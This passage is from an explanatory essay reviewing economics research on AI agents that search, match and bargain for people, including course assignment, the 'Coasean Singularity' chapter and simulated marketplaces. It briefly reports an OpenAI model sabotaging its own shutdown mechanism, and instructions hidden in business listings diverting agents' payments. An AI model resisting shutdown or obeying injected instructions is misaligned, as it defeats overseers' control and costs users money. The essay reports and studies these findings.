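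With one attribute, the closest of *m* people is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away, so the searcher can get as close as they like by meeting enough people. A larger platform can't achieve this, because two clones may match perfectly while the people they represent don't. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people gives a better match on average than a platform of any size. Liang proved that there is always some number of meetings that does so, and that with enough attributes, two meetings are enough.

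This happens because the errors add up. In a simulation with 10,000 candidates, two meetings did better than the platform once there were about 150 attributes. At that point, the clones of two identical people would typically be nearly 4 apart, although no candidate is really more than 1 away from the searcher. Errors therefore largely determine which clones look compatible.

But meeting two people doesn't help much either. With 150 attributes, the average distance to one random person is 0.993, and the average distance to the closer of two is 0.990. The theorem shows that the platform loses its advantage, but not that two dates are enough to find a good partner.

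Liang also assumed that people judge everyone they meet perfectly, whereas the Prolific participants didn't finish sorting 50 tasks. Those tasks probably differed in only a few ways that mattered, such as length, topic and equipment, and Liang acknowledged that the theorem may not be relevant if a few attributes decide the match. Liang's argument is a stronger challenge to the larger uses that Rusak and colleagues proposed, including dating and matching travelling nurses with hospitals, where someone has to choose a person.

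One compromise is to let the AI make a shortlist and then meet the people on it. Liang conjectured that, with enough attributes, this would be worse than meeting one more person chosen at random. But more accurate clones would help, because for any fixed number of attributes, the best match on a large enough platform approaches perfect as their errors shrink to zero.

Accuracy may also differ between people. When Liang gave one of two otherwise identical groups more accurate clones, the platform was more likely to choose someone from that group. People who describe themselves badly might face a similar disadvantage. *Agentic Interactions* reports an experiment in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them. The results varied systematically with who wrote the instructions.

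### Course schedules and matching markets

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies written descriptions of preferences to university course assignment. Parkes was one of the six authors. Students may value two courses more together if they complement each other and less if they overlap. An existing system, Course Match, asks students to score individual courses and pairs of courses, but students often make mistakes when they do this.

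In the new method, each student also writes a paragraph about their preferences. An LLM uses it to answer roughly 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. These answers help train a separate neural network to estimate how much the student would value any schedule. The resulting schedules were worth 19.3% more to students than those based on the scores alone, and 74% of students did better. An earlier method, in which students answer 20 such questions themselves, had raised the value by 14.2%.

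The LLM answered about 72% of the questions correctly. To see how much accuracy mattered, the researchers replaced it with a simulated respondent that made random mistakes:

| Correct answers | Change in the value of the schedule |
| --- | --- |
| 70% | +26.5% |
| 65% | +18.0% |
| 60% | +4.3% |
| 55% | −14.2% |

At 55% accuracy, students would have been better off without the extra answers. The real LLM produced a smaller gain than the simulated respondent with 70% accuracy, perhaps because its mistakes followed a pattern, which made them harder to average out. When the LLM wasn't prompted to reason through the courses step by step first, its accuracy fell to about 60% and the gain was no longer statistically significant.

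No students took part in these experiments. An LLM wrote the paragraphs from known utilities, so Soumalias and colleagues could check their results against those utilities, which Rusak and colleagues couldn't do. But Soumalias and colleagues had no evidence of how well students describe their own tastes, and a real student may forget to mention something important. Every course also had unlimited places, so nobody competed for them.

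An AI's recommendations can also be consistent without following the user's preferences. Kops and Tsakas (2026) modelled an AI that may misinterpret the available options before recommending one, and showed that its recommendations can fit more than one set of preferences.

LLMs can have other roles in matching markets. *Reasoning with Preference Constraints* (2025) is a benchmark of 369 college admission problems, each with up to 20 students, in which LLMs work out the assignments themselves. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino made LLM agents the participants. The agents generally reached more stable and efficient matches through a central mechanism than through free negotiation.

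These agents also reported their preferences honestly much more often than people had in comparable experiments with two of the mechanisms. If the same is true under Hylland-Zeckhauser, misreporting may be less of a problem when agents act for people. But an agent that misunderstands someone's tastes can still report the wrong preferences, even if it reports them honestly.

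## What do Rusak and co-authors expect when AI agents act for people in markets?

"The Coasean Singularity?", a chapter by Shahidi and colleagues for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume on transformative AI, considers what might happen if AI agents searched, compared, bargained and signed contracts for people. In the experiments on written tastes, an LLM worked out what people wanted and a mechanism assigned the tasks. Most markets have no such mechanism, so people have to do this work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

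The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that transaction costs help explain why firms exist. A company could buy each hour of bookkeeping from whoever offered the best price that day. But it would have to find the bookkeepers, agree terms, write contracts and check the work, so it is often cheaper to employ one. If agents can do these jobs at little cost, Shahidi and colleagues expect what firms buy and what they do themselves to change significantly. The direction of the change isn't obvious, because agents could also make it cheaper to manage work inside a firm.

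Rusak and co-authors state in a footnote that they do not consider artificial superintelligence, so the chapter contains no view on whether people might lose control of AI or whether AI could cause human extinction.

### Who would use an agent?

Demand for AI agents depends on what the agents achieve, since few people enjoy the search itself. An agent can be worth using because it decides better than the person it acts for, or because it decides about as well, or even slightly worse, with much less effort. Suppose the best phone contract would save someone $60 a year but take three hours to find, and they value their time at $25 an hour. Finding it themselves would take $75 worth of their time, more than the contract would save in a year. An agent that costs $1 and finds a contract saving $50 would still be worth using, even though it missed the best contract.

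Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already hire human agents, such as property and recruitment, or where large platforms such as Upwork and Airbnb help people find each other. The stakes in these markets are often high, and one side may have far more experience. For example, a household that buys a home once a decade might be dealing with people who sell homes every day.

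Microsoft researcher David Rothschild discussed the chapter in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*. He found this prediction convincing for the period when agents help with existing ways of working. He suggested that once businesses redesign their work around agents, the gains may come from small, frequent transactions that no person would bother with, such as paying a fraction of a cent for a piece of content.

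### Learning preferences and honouring them

Shahidi and colleagues define the alignment problem as eliciting the principal's preferences and ensuring that the agent honours them. This definition includes the principal-agent problem in economics, where the preferences are already known and the difficulty is stopping a self-interested agent from shirking.

An agent can fail to learn what a person wants because the person can't state their preferences fully or consistently, or because the agent misinterprets what they say. This risk grows with the number of things the person cares about. Someone selling a house mainly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent only has to learn how much money the seller would give up to sell sooner. A buyer may care about commute, schools, neighbourhood, layout, light and resale value, and small errors about each can add up, as in Liang's model. Shahidi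 and colleagues therefore expect people to delegate more readily when their preferences are simple.

This seems to conflict with their list of early markets, which includes home buying and dating. Both could hold if agents do the searching and leave the choice to the person. Rothschild thought the chapter should have put more emphasis on this distinction between assisting and transacting, because a misunderstanding costs much more if the agent can commit the buyer's money.

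An agent also has to know when to act and when to ask. In slides that Horton presented at an NBER workshop in September 2025, Shahidi and colleagues gave the example of buying a grill. A person might ask for a particular brand, any good grill, or pleasant meals with the family, which may not require a grill. A more capable agent can work from a vaguer request, but it then makes more of the decisions. Asking for approval at every step would take up the time the agent was meant to save, and they predicted that the big gains would come from completing several steps without asking. They didn't offer a rule for when an agent should stop and ask.

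In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want to keep. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own ideas, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. More participants preferred the adviser (44%) than the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gains. Players often changed or ignored suggestions from the adviser and the coach that would have created more value.

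That is evidence against asking for approval too often. But the researchers told every player exactly what each chip was worth to them. The delegate therefore had no complicated preferences to misunderstand, which made its task more like selling a house than buying one.

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), written for the same NBER project, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe alignment more broadly. Developers can't be sure what the agents they train end up optimising. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which an OpenAI model sabotaged a mechanism for switching it off. An agent like that could fail to honour someone's preferences even if it understood them perfectly. Shahidi and colleagues' definition covers this failure, but they write much more about how agents learn preferences.

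### Whose agent is it?

An agent may understand its user but still be built to serve someone else. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies. The second name comes from the way a bowling alley lends shoes. Either type can be general ("horizontal") or specialised ("vertical").

| Type of agent | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
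| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bring-your-own, general | An assistant that shops at both Walmart and Amazon | Can compare platforms using one record of the user's preferences | Platforms may restrict its access |
| Bring-your-own, specialised | A job-search agent that works across several sites | Better at its task while still working for the user | Of little use for other tasks |
| Bowling-shoe, general | An assistant built into a phone | Convenient, with access to the supplier's own tools | The supplier may favour its own products |
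| Bowling-shoe, specialised | A retailer's own shopping agent | Best performance on that retailer's site | Highest risk of steering, and hardest to inspect |

A platform can steer customers without lying to them, since its agent may not consider better offers elsewhere. Pricing could make this worse. Human agents often charge a percentage of the deal, but software costs almost nothing to copy, so suppliers may give AI agents away and earn money from advertising. Fradkin was working for Amazon when the chapter came out. The authors disclosed this and said the views were not the company's.

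The workshop slides included a prediction that fear of manipulation would push markets towards agents supplied by platforms in controlled environments. Rothschild expected consumers to end up with their own assistants, which would deal directly with businesses' agents. In this view, today's agents that click through websites like a person are a temporary solution, because businesses have good reasons to block them.

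Some AI agents already act for people in markets. In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily stopped the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, as LaMontagne reported in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and Hofman, 2025) argues that the rules for communication between agents will determine how widely people share in the economic opportunities from generative AI. If platforms can keep outside agents away, they can also keep customers from leaving. Shahidi told LaMontagne that either outside agents or platforms' own agents could win, depending on what firms build and what access regulators protect.

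### Prices, congestion and charges

The internet mostly didn't make prices converge, though many economists expected it to because shoppers could compare prices so easily. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as their productivity rose, so they gave up more by spending an hour comparing prices. An hour of an AI agent's time costs little, so it can compare every offer or spend months negotiating with several landlords at once.

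Prices could still rise. If an agent finds a tent that suits a buyer perfectly, a rival seller will have trouble winning that buyer over by charging $5 less. Firms may also make prices hard to compare, a practice called price obfuscation. A seller could add unrelated products to an offer to confuse the agent, or show the agent one price and charge another at checkout. And if agents reveal how much the people they act for would pay, firms can set personal prices, which might allow more sales but leave most of the gain with the seller.

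Hadfield and Koh add that agents' mistakes could distort prices for everyone. In a large market, independent errors roughly cancel out. But if millions of agents share a bias towards the same marketplace, their errors don't cancel out, and prices become a worse guide to what people want.

Congestion can arise even when every agent does what its principal wants. Suppose 200 people each apply for five of 100 vacancies. Each employer gets ten applications on average. If agents make applying almost effortless and everyone applies for 50 jobs, each employer gets 100 applications, but there are still only 100 vacancies. A tailored cover letter is also no longer evidence that the applicant made an effort. No applicant gains by being the only one to apply for fewer jobs, so the market needs rules that limit or discourage applications.

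Shahidi and colleagues discuss two main remedies, proof of personhood and charges. Proof of personhood shows that an account belongs to a unique person. The World Foundation, for example, does this with iris scans. Such proof would make it harder for one person to pose as a thousand applicants, but that person could still send a thousand applications under one name. Charges address the volume more directly. A social network could charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents for access. Like a pollution tax, these charges make people pay for the costs they impose on others.

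Agents could also make it easier to ask sensitive questions. For example, a job applicant may want to ask about maternity leave but worry about what the question would reveal. If both sides agree in advance that their agents will ask every legally permitted question, asking this one reveals nothing. The applicant's agent then passes on only the relevant answers.

The chapter leaves most regulatory questions open. If an agent makes a harmful mistake, the law could hold the user responsible for carelessness, or the developer responsible regardless of fault. A 2024 European Union directive extended product liability to software and its updates. Privacy rules involve a trade-off because an agent needs personal information to represent someone well, but could leak it or use it to infer other private facts, such as a pregnancy. Platforms want payment when outside agents use their data, while the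 agents' suppliers may see restrictions as an attempt to shut out competitors. Shahidi and colleagues are firmer on market power, and want regulators to require interoperability so that users can take their agents from one service to another.

Rusak and co-authors don't predict whether people will be better off overall, which they call an empirical question. The workshop slides label the two extremes "Econ 101, but True" and "Robot Ripoff Hell".

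### What later tests found

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, including Rothschild, built a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating, and an order that missed any of them was worth nothing. They valued a correct order at twice its average price. If that average was $20, a correct order for $18 gave the customer a gain of $22, while a wrong one for $15 meant a loss of $15.

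When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. They did less well with an ordinary search tool. Lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of these models contacted only a small share of the businesses, although Shahidi and colleagues had expected agents to search exhaustively where people can only sample.

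The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third, so a restaurant could gain more from replying quickly than from better food. The strongest models mostly resisted fake awards and invented reviews, which fits the workshop slides' prediction that misleading advertising would be a minor problem. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and instructions hidden in a business's description often diverted all of these models' payments.

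The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes. Rothschild had argued that researchers should judge agents against the people they would replace, not against perfection. No people shopped in this market, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better than the agents.

*Agentic Interactions* does compare agents with people. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. A price of $19,000 would give the buyer $3,000 of that and the seller $1,000. Other participants bargained with each other directly under the same conditions.

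Outcomes between agents varied at least as much as those between people, even though the agents ran on similar software. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about them, and a numerical summary of the instructions explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. These results complicate Shahidi and colleagues' argument about simple preferences, because all the participants had the same simple goal, a good price, but some were much better than others at telling an agent how to get it.

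Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers contrary evidence. In December 2025, Claude agents interviewed 69 of the company's employees and then traded their belongings without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, in total. In parallel versions of the market, the researchers gave some people a weaker model. The median price was $12, and for the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

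The two results may not conflict as much as they seem to. Anthropic tested one kind of instruction in a small, friendly market, while the Camry participants wrote a whole strategy and could rehearse it. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, which is perhaps more worrying. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for people with the stronger model. Shahidi and colleagues expect users to look for reliable information about how well agents perform, but these ratings suggest that personal experience may not provide it. The interviews took less than ten minutes and missed some things. For example, one employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

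None of these experiments tested congestion. Imas and Krishnan tested it for *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* by simulating customers' agents contacting service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%. If providers had sent as many replies as before, the extra requests would have lowered the response rate only to about 10%. So if the figures share a baseline, providers must also have sent fewer replies, which the essay doesn't explain.

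Introducing prices restored most of the lost welfare. With 100 customers and 100 providers, 10,000 possible pairs could exchange messages. If each participant can respond to a price instead, the number of messages grows roughly with the number of participants rather than pairs. The result supports Shahidi and colleagues' case for charges. But the 88% figure depends on how much attention the simulated providers had and how burdensome each reply was. In a real market, providers could also use agents to answer.

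### What can be credited to Rusak?

Shahidi and colleagues state that all five authors contributed equally. Fradkin and Horton order authors by seniority, so Rusak's place as second author doesn't show who wrote what. As of August 2026, the chapter was forthcoming in the NBER volume, though the working paper had been available since 2025.

Horton presented the work at the NBER workshop, and LaMontagne quoted Manning and Shahidi. Rusak doesn't appear to have given a solo talk or interview on the subject, or written a solo essay about it. The chapter is therefore good evidence of what Rusak was willing to publish jointly, but it doesn't show which arguments Rusak proposed or whether the co-authors disagreed. The clearest link to Rusak's other research is the passage on matching people from written descriptions, which cites the April 2025 study by Rusak, Manning and Horton.
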